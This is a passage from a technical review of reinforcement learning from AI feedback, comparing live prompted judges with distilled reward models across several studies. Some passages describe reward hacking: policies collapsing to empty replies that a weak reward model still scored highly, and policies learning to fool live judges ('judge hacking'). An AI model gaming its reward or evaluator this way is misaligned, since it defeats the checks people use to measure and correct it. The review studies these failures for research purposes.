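The reward model's small size is an equally plausible cause, because Guo and colleagues followed Lee and colleagues' recipe, which distils the large judge into an XS reward model. Guo and colleagues neither refreshed the reward model during training, which would test the staleness explanation, nor distilled the labels into a larger network, which would test the size explanation.

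The choice of evaluator also weakens the evidence. No human raters saw the policy trained on the reward model's labels. Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro as evaluator to reduce the risk of rewarding a policy for exploiting PaLM 2, but they gave it the same summarization prompt as the training judge. It matched human choices on 69.3% of summary pairs, compared with 73.2% for PaLM 2 Large. Because it shares the live judge's instructions, and perhaps its biases, it may favour the policy trained on that judge. In the four-way comparison, people also strongly preferred the live-judge policy to RLAIF, which gives some reassurance about the direction of the result.

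Online DPO still commonly uses a reward model as the labeller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version where the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers form the pair. The guide lists having no distribution shift as one advantage of the method. This holds for the training pairs, since the current policy writes the answers, but a fixed reward model was still trained on older ones.

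### Longer answers under the live judge

Guo and colleagues found that online AI feedback made answers significantly longer. To check whether length explained the result, they sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and plotted the average human quality score of each group. Online DPO scored higher than the other three policies at every comparable length.

Unlike Lee and colleagues' regression, this check doesn't assume a particular relation between length and preference. But it compares summaries of different posts. A policy that usually writes long summaries may write a short one only when the post is simple, so its short summaries may be easier to get right. If raters saw about 100 posts, each group has only about 17 summaries per policy. The plot leaves out the policy trained on the reward model's labels, so the closest comparison of the two scorers has no control for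 length.

In a second experiment, on Anthropic's helpful dialogues, Guo and colleagues changed length directly. They trained three policies with the same method but different instructions to the judge.

| Instruction to the judge | Average answer length | Human quality score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer helpful answers | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Prefer the shorter answer when quality is similar | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
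| Prefer helpful and shorter answers | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |

The supervised baseline scored 3.19, so cutting answers to a third of their length reduced the gain from training from 0.89 points to 0.07. The longer answers may have been more helpful, or raters may have liked length for its own sake. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the new instructions told the judge to trade some helpfulness for brevity. It does show that a live judge is easier to adjust, since a few words in the prompt changed its preference for length, while a reward model would have needed new labels and another round of training.

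### Stronger reward models and smaller budgets

The reward model in Guo and colleagues' experiment was small and is now old. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO with more recent labellers. They mainly tested whether careful selection of pairs beats random selection, but their random-selection runs also compare labellers under the same loss. They trained three small policies on Anthropic's harmlessness data for 625 steps, three times each. Either one of three reward models or a prompted GPT-5-mini chose the better answer.

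The labeller in each run also computed that run's win rate, so the win rates can't be used to rank the labellers. Oh and colleagues therefore measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which are scored without the labeller. The table gives that change in percentage points.

| Labeller | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | −11.5 | −5.3 | −12.4 |
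| Beaver-7B (safety reward model) | −1.3 | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (strong reward model) | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini (prompted judge) | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Training with the weakest reward model seriously damaged all three policies, although their win rates under that model often exceeded 90%. Some runs collapsed completely while others with the same settings did not, so the averages hide wide variation. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver-7B as labeller, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet Beaver-7B still scored them above the baseline's replies more than 70% of the time.

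The strong reward model did as little damage as GPT-5-mini, so a fixed reward model doesn't always fail under online DPO. The failure in Guo and colleagues' experiment may be due in large part to the small network they used. But the evidence is indirect. None of these reward models learned from GPT-5-mini's labels, so the table doesn't measure what distillation loses. Benchmark accuracy detects collapse but is a poor measure of whether one policy's replies are better than another's. The settings that Oh and colleagues list for GPT-5 judges also include a learning rate five times lower, which makes collapse less likely with any labeller.

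A limit on judge calls can also reverse the ranking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, used only about 1,700 calls to a GPT judge. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on a small set of instructions, had it write four answers to each of several thousand prompts, and sent a sample of the answers to the judge for a score and a written justification. In one run they made preference pairs directly from these scores. In the other they used the scores to train a second Llama-2 7B as an evaluator, which labelled about nine times as many pairs. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of answers to instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. DPO on the directly scored pairs improved the policy by less than 0.1% over its supervised starting point, compared with more than 1% for the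 pairs labelled by the evaluator.

The gains are small, but the experiment shows why a distilled scorer can be the better choice when judge calls are scarce. The policy needed more pairs than the judge could label. Chen and colleagues also trained the evaluator on the policy's own answers and labelled only one round of data, so the evaluator had no initial mismatch with the policy and no time to become outdated. Guo and colleagues had effectively unlimited judge calls and a reward model trained on other models' answers, both of which favour the live judge.

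### Scores instead of choices

Online DPO trains only on which answer won, so ratings of 9 and 3 have the same effect as ratings of 7 and 6. He et al. designed Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) to use the ratings themselves.

At each step the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the judge rates each from 1 to 10. The algorithm subtracts the average rating of the four and rescales the differences across the batch to give an advantage $\tilde{A}_i$. It then raises the log-probability of every answer, in proportion to a weight:

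$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = \min\Big(20,\; \Big(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i \mid x)}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} e^{\tilde{A}_i/(\alpha+\beta)}\Big)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the supervised baseline. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties for moving away from the baseline and from $\pi_t$ respectively. The first factor gives less weight to answers that are now much more probable than under the baseline.

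He and colleagues set $\alpha + \beta$ to 0.05, which multiplies the advantage by 20 before the exponential. Ignoring the first factor, an answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average gets the maximum weight of 20, and one 0.15 below average gets 0.05. If the batch's standard deviation is one rating point, ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 6 give weights of 20, 1, 1 and almost 0. With these settings, the method mostly trains the policy to copy its own above-average answers and loses much of the fine detail in the ratings.

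In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the live judge, using the same summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness data as the Google studies. GPT-4-Turbo compared each policy with the supervised baseline on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the win rate of each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three runs, and, in brackets, the average answer length in characters.

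| Method | Source of the reward | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | human labels | 67% (160) | 81% (275) | 78% (115) |
| Online DPO | judge's choices | 78% (207) | 90% (654) | 84% (45) |
| PPO | judge's ratings | 66% (146) | 73% (185) | 82% (29) |
| RLOO | judge's ratings | 80% (162) | 88% (379) | 85% (49) |
| Best-of-four fine-tuning | judge's ratings | 98% (409) | 88% (502) | 84% (51) |
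| DAR | judge's ratings | 98% (250) | 93% (362) | 86% (51) |

RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Best-of-four fine-tuning trains the policy on the highest-rated of its four answers to each prompt.

No two rows differ only in the source of the reward. Offline and online DPO use the same loss, but offline DPO learned from people's labels on old answers and online DPO from a judge's labels on new ones. Online DPO and DAR use the same judge, but they give it different tasks and use different algorithms. Although He and colleagues describe PPO and RLOO as online RLHF methods, in this experiment both learned from the live judge's ratings, without a reward model. DAR therefore outperformed two other algorithms that received the same reward.

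The last four rows show how much the algorithm alone can matter. With the same judge and rating prompt, win rates on summaries ranged from 66% for PPO to 98% for DAR. He and colleagues say that PPO was very sensitive to its settings and that they failed to find good ones for all three tasks. This 32-point spread is far wider than the gap between direct and distilled RLAIF in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so we can learn little about the scorer from a comparison that also changes the algorithm.

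Differences in length also make the ranking harder to interpret. DAR's summaries were about 54% longer than RLOO's, and He and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for length. On helpfulness, though, online DPO's answers were almost twice as long as DAR's but won slightly less often. RLOO's and online DPO's win rates were within two points of each other on all three tasks, but RLOO's answers were much shorter on summaries and helpfulness. Ratings may therefore encourage less padding than pairwise choices, though the two runs also used different algorithms. He and colleagues report that methods trained on ratings needed only a fifth to a third as many judge labels to reach their plateau.

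A second experiment used a reward model instead of a live judge. He and colleagues continued training Qwen2-7B-Instruct with a reward model that other researchers had built from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and human preference data. GPT-4 then scored the policies out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations. DAR scored 8.53, RLOO 8.50, best-of-four fine-tuning 8.42 and the starting model 8.40. The DAR and RLOO scores each varied by about 0.07 between runs, so the 0.03 difference between them could easily be due to chance.

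## How judge size, prompts and scoring format change the result

Guo and colleagues compared a very large live judge, PaLM 2 Large, with a very small reward model distilled from it. To see how much the judge's size contributed to its better result, they repeated the online DPO run on Reddit summaries with two smaller judges, PaLM 2 Small and PaLM 2 XS, keeping the policy, loss and judging prompt the same.

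### Smaller live judges

Gemini Pro compared the three resulting policies with the same four opponents. The table gives the share of comparisons that each online DPO policy won.

| Opponent | XS judge | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Offline DPO, human labels | 36% | 47% | 82% |
| RLAIF, reward model distilled from PaLM 2 Large | 41% | 52% | 82% |
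| RLHF | 50% | 64% | 87% |

Training with any of the judges improved on the supervised baseline, but only the large judge clearly beat RLAIF. The XS judge did worse than RLAIF, even though the RLAIF reward model was also an XS network, trained on a large judge's labels. The update rule can't explain this, because online DPO had beaten RLAIF when both used that reward model. On this evidence, an experimenter limited to a small scorer during training would do better to distil a large judge than to prompt a small one.

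The human evidence on summaries from Lee and colleagues points the other way. Their direct RLAIF policy, with an XS judge, beat the baseline slightly more often than the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's distilled labels (74% against 71%). The evaluators differed, and so did the judge's task. Lee and colleagues' live judge rated one summary at a time, while Guo and colleagues' chose between two, which is a task that PaLM 2 XS did badly. Lee and colleagues measured how badly on summary pairs with confident human labels:

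| Judge | Labeller accuracy | Same position chosen after a swap | Position it usually favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | first |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | second |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | second |

Position bias could account for most of the accuracy gap between the two smaller judges, XS and Small. If a judge is right only half the time on pairs where it picks the same position whichever way the summaries are ordered, its accuracy on the remaining pairs, where it responds to the summaries themselves, would be 79% for XS, 80% for Small and 84% for Large.

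A small judge's position bias does more harm when its choices feed directly into online DPO than when its probabilities serve as soft labels for a reward model. Suppose the XS judge gives summary A a 0.05 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.93 when A comes second. The average is 0.49, so online DPO labels B as preferred, and the policy learns from this pair as strongly as from one with an average of 0.05. As a soft label for a reward model, 0.49 would do almost no harm.

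More accurate judges produced better policies, but the gain in accuracy didn't predict the size of the improvement. Moving from XS to Small added 11 points of accuracy and multiplied the policy's odds of winning by 1.4 to 1.7, depending on the opponent. Moving from Small to Large added only 4 points but multiplied the odds by 3.0 to 5.2. If judges made only random errors, the move from XS to Small should have helped more. The two studies used different judge prompts, though, since Lee and colleagues had their judges write out reasoning first.

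Gemini Pro may also have overstated the last step, if its preferences are closest to PaLM 2 Large's. Human raters gave the XS judge's policy an average quality score of 3.41 out of 5, which confirms that it is much worse than the large judge's policy (3.95). But they rated it almost the same as offline DPO (3.46), which Gemini Pro preferred 64% of the time.

### Judges weaker than the policy

A judge can be smaller than the policy and still improve it. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Small on helpful dialogue, once with an XS judge and once with a Large one. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, the policy trained with the XS judge beat its supervised baseline in 77% of comparisons and a policy trained with offline DPO in 59%. With the Large judge, the figures were 92% and 89%.

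Guo and colleagues say the weak judge succeeded because choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. The result doesn't show that weak judges are generally better than human labels collected in advance. The policy trained with the XS judge had lost to offline DPO on summaries, and the dialogue experiment changed both the task and the policy's size.

Among more recent judges, size can make almost no difference. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes a method for writing training questions together with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading the answers. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B by GRPO with three judges, keeping the questions, rubrics and settings fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then evaluated the policies on difficult and creative prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard and on PLawBench, a legal benchmark.

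| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, difficult | Arena-Hard, creative | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with the smallest judge scored highest on two of the three tests, and the policies' scores were always less than two points apart. Sonnet 4.6 didn't favour the policy trained on its own verdicts. *QUBRIC* argues that once a judge has a rubric, what matters is how reliably it applies the criteria. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include a weak judge, since even Qwen3-32B is far more capable than PaLM 2 XS. Sonnet 4.6 also rewarded longer answers, so more of its policy's answers ran into the length limit, which the scores don't show.

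Parameter count is also a poor guide to how deeply a judge can be exploited when comparing model families. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school math problems with live judges that had no access to the correct answers. Within a family, the policies fooled the larger judge less deeply. But judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 on the study's scale for depth of exploitation. A larger judge may also only delay exploitation, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found with fine-tuned judges that gave scores without reasoning.

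### Changing the prompt

Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt they gave PaLM 2 Large. The base prompt only asked which answer was better, while the detailed prompt defined the qualities of a good answer, as instructions for human annotators do. Either prompt could also include worked examples or ask the judge to reason before choosing. The table shows labeller accuracy for some combinations.

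| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not run | not run |

No prompt was best for all three tasks. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on harmlessness but lowered it on the other two tasks, and with eight examples, accuracy on summaries fell by nearly eight points. Sampling sixteen chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts also lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

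Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts even when the request stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, compares a judge's agreement across rewordings with its agreement across repeats of one prompt. For a set of 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordinal scale and by 0.057 on the next most affected task. Direct RLAIF also uses an ordinal scale, a rating from 1 to 10, so its rewards may depend more on the exact wording than pairwise choices do.

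### The less accurate reward model that trained the better policy

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better prompt leads to a better policy by training two summarization policies, each with its own distilled reward model. The first reward model learned from labels that PaLM 2 Large produced with the base prompt (76.1% accurate), and the second from labels it produced with the detailed prompt and reasoning (78.0%). People preferred the second policy's summaries to the first's 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length. Against the supervised baseline, the second policy won 67% of comparisons and the first won 63%.

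The reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate. It matched held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the one trained on the base prompt's labels. The table compares these two with Lee and colleagues' other reward models for summaries. A range means that they measured the policy in two experiments.

| Labels for the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Policy's win rate against the baseline | Length-adjusted |
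|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.3% | 73–74% | 61–67% |
| PaLM 2 Large, base prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 67–71% | 59–63% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with reasoning | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The policy trained with the second most accurate reward model had the lowest raw win rate, even though that reward model was 11.5 points more accurate than the least accurate one.

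Lee and colleagues caution that the prompt experiment compared only two policies. The adjusted 55% is also close enough to 50% that the policies may be equally good at equal length. But even a tie would mean that nearly four points of extra reward-model accuracy did not produce a better policy.

This is a problem for any comparison that reports only accuracy. Checking only the reward models would have led an experimenter to choose the base prompt, while checking only the judge's labels would have led them to choose the detailed prompt. Similarly, a reward model distilled from a prompted judge may agree with people more often than the judge does on a fixed set of pairs, as the one distilled from PaLM 2 XS probably did, and still train a worse policy.

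### Why accuracy and usefulness come apart

Accuracy counts how often a scorer ranks two answers correctly and ignores how far apart it puts them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the distance matters for training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. For training by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO, the time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound:

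$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training, and $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the policy's network. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

Suppose two reward models score four answers, listed in order of increasing quality. The first gives 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, so it ranks every pair correctly, and the variance of its scores is 0.000125. The second gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. It gets one of the six pairs wrong, but its variance is 0.092, about 735 times as large. The lower bound on training time scales with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is about nine times as long with the first model. A KL penalty makes the problem worse, because tiny differences in reward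 can't offset the penalty for moving away from the baseline.

In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy reward with higher variance could train a better policy than the true reward. They also proved that a reward model can distinguish well between one policy's answers but poorly between another's, so accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't measure how well it trains policies.

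The theory may explain Lee and colleagues' result. Reasoning first may make a judge favor one answer more strongly, which would produce more extreme soft labels and a reward model with a wider spread of scores. This is a conjecture, because Lee and colleagues did not report that spread. A policy learns slowly from a low-variance reward, but a scorer with high variance and poor accuracy will quickly push it in the wrong direction.

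A scorer's accuracy predicts how well it chooses among existing answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers from one policy. Their average benchmark scores, which mostly measure accuracy, correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The researchers then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60, provided that they came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Several of the top-scoring reward models came from a different line, and these often failed to improve the policy.

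*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. In *RewardBench 2*, very poor reward models trained poor policies, but above that level accuracy stopped mattering much. The *RewardBench 2* results also suggest an advantage for distilled reward models, because developers often build them from the policy's own supervised baseline. A prompted judge usually comes from a different model than the policy, but *RewardBench 2* didn't test whether this harms prompted judges as it does reward models.

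### True-or-false verdicts, ratings and ties

The format of the judge's answer limits how finely the reward can separate the policy's answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, changed the format and kept the rest of the training fixed. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, by GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, and a live judge checked the answer against each criterion. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. With weight $w_k$ for criterion $k$, and $z_k$ equal to 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not, the reward is

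$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

With five equally weighted criteria, this reward can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. An answer that meets four criteria and half-meets the fifth scores 0.8, the same as one that meets four and ignores the fifth. If the judge instead rates each criterion from 0 to 10, the reward has 51 possible values, and the first answer scores 0.9 while the second still scores 0.8.

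Ties weaken GRPO's signal even when some rewards in a group differ. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of the eight answers in a group score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 (54%) are ties. The group mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so the advantages are 0.47 for each of the six tied answers, −0.28 for the answer that scored 0.6 and −2.56 for the one that scored 0. The update mostly teaches the policy to avoid the worst answer. It pushes up the six tied answers equally, even if one is much better than the rest.

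Switching from true-or-false verdicts to ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the trained policies on two medical test sets (HealthBench and RaR-Medicine) and two scientific ones (ResearchQA and RaR-Science). Each cell gives the mean score over repeated runs, with true-or-false verdicts first and ratings second.

| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
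|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140, 0.139 | 0.266, 0.255 | 0.371, 0.400 | 0.302, 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158, 0.164 | 0.280, 0.285 | 0.383, 0.402 | 0.334, 0.349 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260, 0.252 | 0.313, 0.315 | 0.558, 0.555 | 0.516, 0.505 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261, 0.269 | 0.321, 0.326 | 0.557, 0.589 | 0.522, 0.520 |

Ratings beat true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence, since coin flips would do at least as well 23% of the time. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as judge, but only three of eight with the 3B judge. Replacing the 3B judge with GPT-OSS-20B raised the policies' scores by an average of 0.011 with true-or-false verdicts and 0.019 with ratings. A finer scale therefore seems to help only if the judge can use it. Most of these differences are small compared with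 the variation between runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which scored the policies, is from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, the judge whose policies it scored higher.

### Whether better judgments trained better policies

To measure how accurate the judgments were, Zhang and colleagues saved answers from training and had three stronger models label them. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. This looks like another case of a less accurate scorer producing a better policy, though the two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating one point away from the reference still earns 0.9.

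A second experiment, on the order of the judge's output, avoids this difficulty because all its verdicts were true or false. The judge wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the 3B judge. This order also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, so more accurate verdicts and better policies mostly went together here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can mislead the verdict that follows. Lee and colleagues had found that reasoning first helped PaLM 2 Large on summaries, so the best order may depend on the judge.

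In the same experiment, ties mattered less than the GRPO arithmetic would predict. With the 3B judge, the verdict-first format produced more tied pairs than the critique-first format in every setting, for example 45.5% against 38.0% for Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, yet it trained policies that were as good or better. The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-20B judging the same policy on medical questions. When it gave verdicts without critiques, 69.4% of pairs tied and 38.8% of groups had identical rewards, compared with 34.8% and 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The policies' scores hardly differed, at 0.262 against 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 against 0.321 on RaR-Medicine. The tie rates come from a single run of 80 steps, but if ties were a main obstacle, doubling them should have lowered the scores noticeably.

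That case also shows how sensitive judges are to wording. Switching GPT-OSS-20B from the verdict-only prompt to the verdict-first prompt, which also asks for a critique after the verdict, cut its tied pairs from 69.4% to 36.2%. The prompts are otherwise the same, and a language model writes from left to right, so the critique itself couldn't have changed the verdict.

Checking all the criteria in one call saves a great deal of computation, but it did more harm with the weak judge, Qwen2.5-3B, than with GPT-OSS-20B, whose judgments changed much less. Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient, especially towards criteria early and in the middle of the list. When it judged Qwen3-1.7B on scientific questions, tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the policy's score on RaR-Science fell from 0.516 to 0.494. Over all 16 comparisons, judging the criteria together gave the better policy six times. With a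 larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge of the same size, judging the criteria together and judging them separately each won two of the four tests, while ratings beat true-or-false verdicts on three.

A judge can also give finer rewards on the same scale if the reward is the probability-weighted average of its possible ratings, as in direct RLAIF. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) describes the same method for scoring steps in mathematical proofs. Ties therefore can't have hurt Lee and colleagues' live XS judge. They could put a live judge at a disadvantage in a GRPO experiment that compares whole-number scores with a scalar reward model, but they did little harm in Zhang and colleagues' runs, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap.

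## Preference data labelled once by different scorers

Offline DPO needs far fewer judgments than training with a live judge. Experimenters sample pairs of answers once, have a scorer pick the better answer in each pair, and train the policy on those choices. To compare two scorers, they label the same pairs with each and train a copy of the same starting policy on each set of labels.

At the start of DPO, opposite labels on a pair produce opposite updates. Let $u_A$ be the update that scorer A's label produces on a pair, and let $a$ be the share of pairs on which scorers A and B agree. The difference between their average first updates is

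$$\bar u_A - \bar u_B = 2(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_A \mid \text{A and B disagree}\big]$$

Two scorers that agree on 80% of pairs train their policies in the same direction on those pairs. Only the other 20% can make the policies differ, so good scorers are unlikely to produce very different policies.

This design can't show staleness, because the scorer labels the starting policy's answers before the policy changes. The policy also can't find a scorer's blind spots by generating new answers, although it can learn any bias already in the labels, such as a preference for length. Label swapping therefore tests how well each scorer judges one fixed set of answers, but not the main argument for a live judge, which the online DPO experiments address.

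### Checklists, plain ratings and scalar reward models

The most widely reused experiment of this kind is by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each of about 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Five scorers labelled the pairs. Three of them were the same prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with different instructions:

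- Checklists: the judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 on every item of a checklist written for that prompt.
- Single rating: the judge gave one rating from 0 to 100, with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist.
- Four ratings: the judge rated instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty from 1 to 5, a scheme from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the four ratings were averaged.
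- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model.
- ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a smaller scalar reward model.

To write a checklist, the 72B model read answers of varying quality from four smaller Qwen models, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. For the first two schemes the judge rated each answer 25 times, and Viswanathan and colleagues took the mean. Where a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a sentence contains a given word, they averaged its verdict with the judge's:

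$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad s_k = \begin{cases} j_k & \text{without a program} \\ (j_k + c_k)/2 & \text{with a program} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, $j_k$ is the judge's mean rating, and $c_k$ is 0 or 100. For the prompt "make a sentence with 'dense'", one item asks whether the word appears (weight 100) and another whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). Suppose an answer omits the word, but the judge mistakenly gives it 80 on the first item, and gives it 90 on the second. The judge's ratings alone would give a total of 84. The program's score of 0 lowers the first item's score to 40 and the total to 61.

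The scorers also influenced which pairs the policy learned from. For each reward model, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the widest gap in scores, and for checklists the 40% with the widest gap on any single item. Two runs could therefore differ in their prompts as well as their labels. Tests with checklist labels suggest that this matters little, since discarding 20% or 40% of the pairs by either rule gave almost the same policy.

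The table gives results on three tests of instruction following. For IFEval, it shows the percentage of prompts whose answers obeyed every checkable instruction under strict scoring. For the other two, it shows the percentage of individual requirements met.

| Labeller | Type | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 |
| Checklists | prompted, with programs | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
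| Single rating | prompted | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 |
| Four ratings | prompted | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| Skywork | scalar | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 |
| ArmoRM | scalar | 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 |

Only the checklist policy had no losses on any of the three tests. This doesn't show that prompted judges are better in general, because the same 72B judge without a checklist did worse than both reward models on InFoBench and made the policy worse on the other two tests. All three tests also score answers against a list of requirements, which is close to what the checklist policy was trained to satisfy.

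Skywork's labels produced a better policy than the checklists on two tests of general conversation, by half a point on Arena-Hard (55.1% against 54.6%) and by almost nine points on AlpacaEval (44.8% against 36.2%). The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for detailed instructions but not for ordinary chat.

Programs account for part of the checklists' advantage. On FollowBench's stricter measure, which counts an answer only if it meets every constraint, the starting policy scored 71.4, programs alone 73.6, the judge alone 73.8, and the full method 75.3. How the 72B model wrote the checklists also mattered. When it wrote them from the prompt without seeing flawed answers, the policy's average IFEval score was 76.9, slightly below the starting policy's 77.3, while the standard method reached 78.6.

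The single rating seems to have failed because the judge gave too many answers full marks. When asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, the policy wrote one correct translation and one jumble of several languages. The single-rating judge gave both 100, while the checklist judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork had the opposite fault in another example, scoring two acceptable sentences 33.1 and 8.0.

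A weak judge is an unlikely explanation. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), a paper on training small models, gives AlpacaEval figures in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human preferences 67.5% of the time, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 68.1% and above the 65.7% for people.

Labelling with checklists took 92 hours on eight H100 chips, compared with about three hours to train each policy. Using five ratings per item instead of 25 cut the time to 40 hours and hardly changed the results on IFEval and InFoBench, but it made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

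### A different rating prompt, a different winner

In another offline comparison, a prompted judge's labels produced a better policy than a Skywork reward model's. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used DPO to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 30,000 pairs. Some of the answers came from the policy and others from a pool of 17 open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated the answers from 0 to 9, and an updated version of the 27B Skywork model scored the same answers. The policy trained on the judge's labels scored higher on all six benchmarks, by 1.4 points on average. Yet the judge was much less accurate than the reward model on RewardBench, a fixed set of labelled pairs, scoring 84.0% to the reward model's 94.3%.

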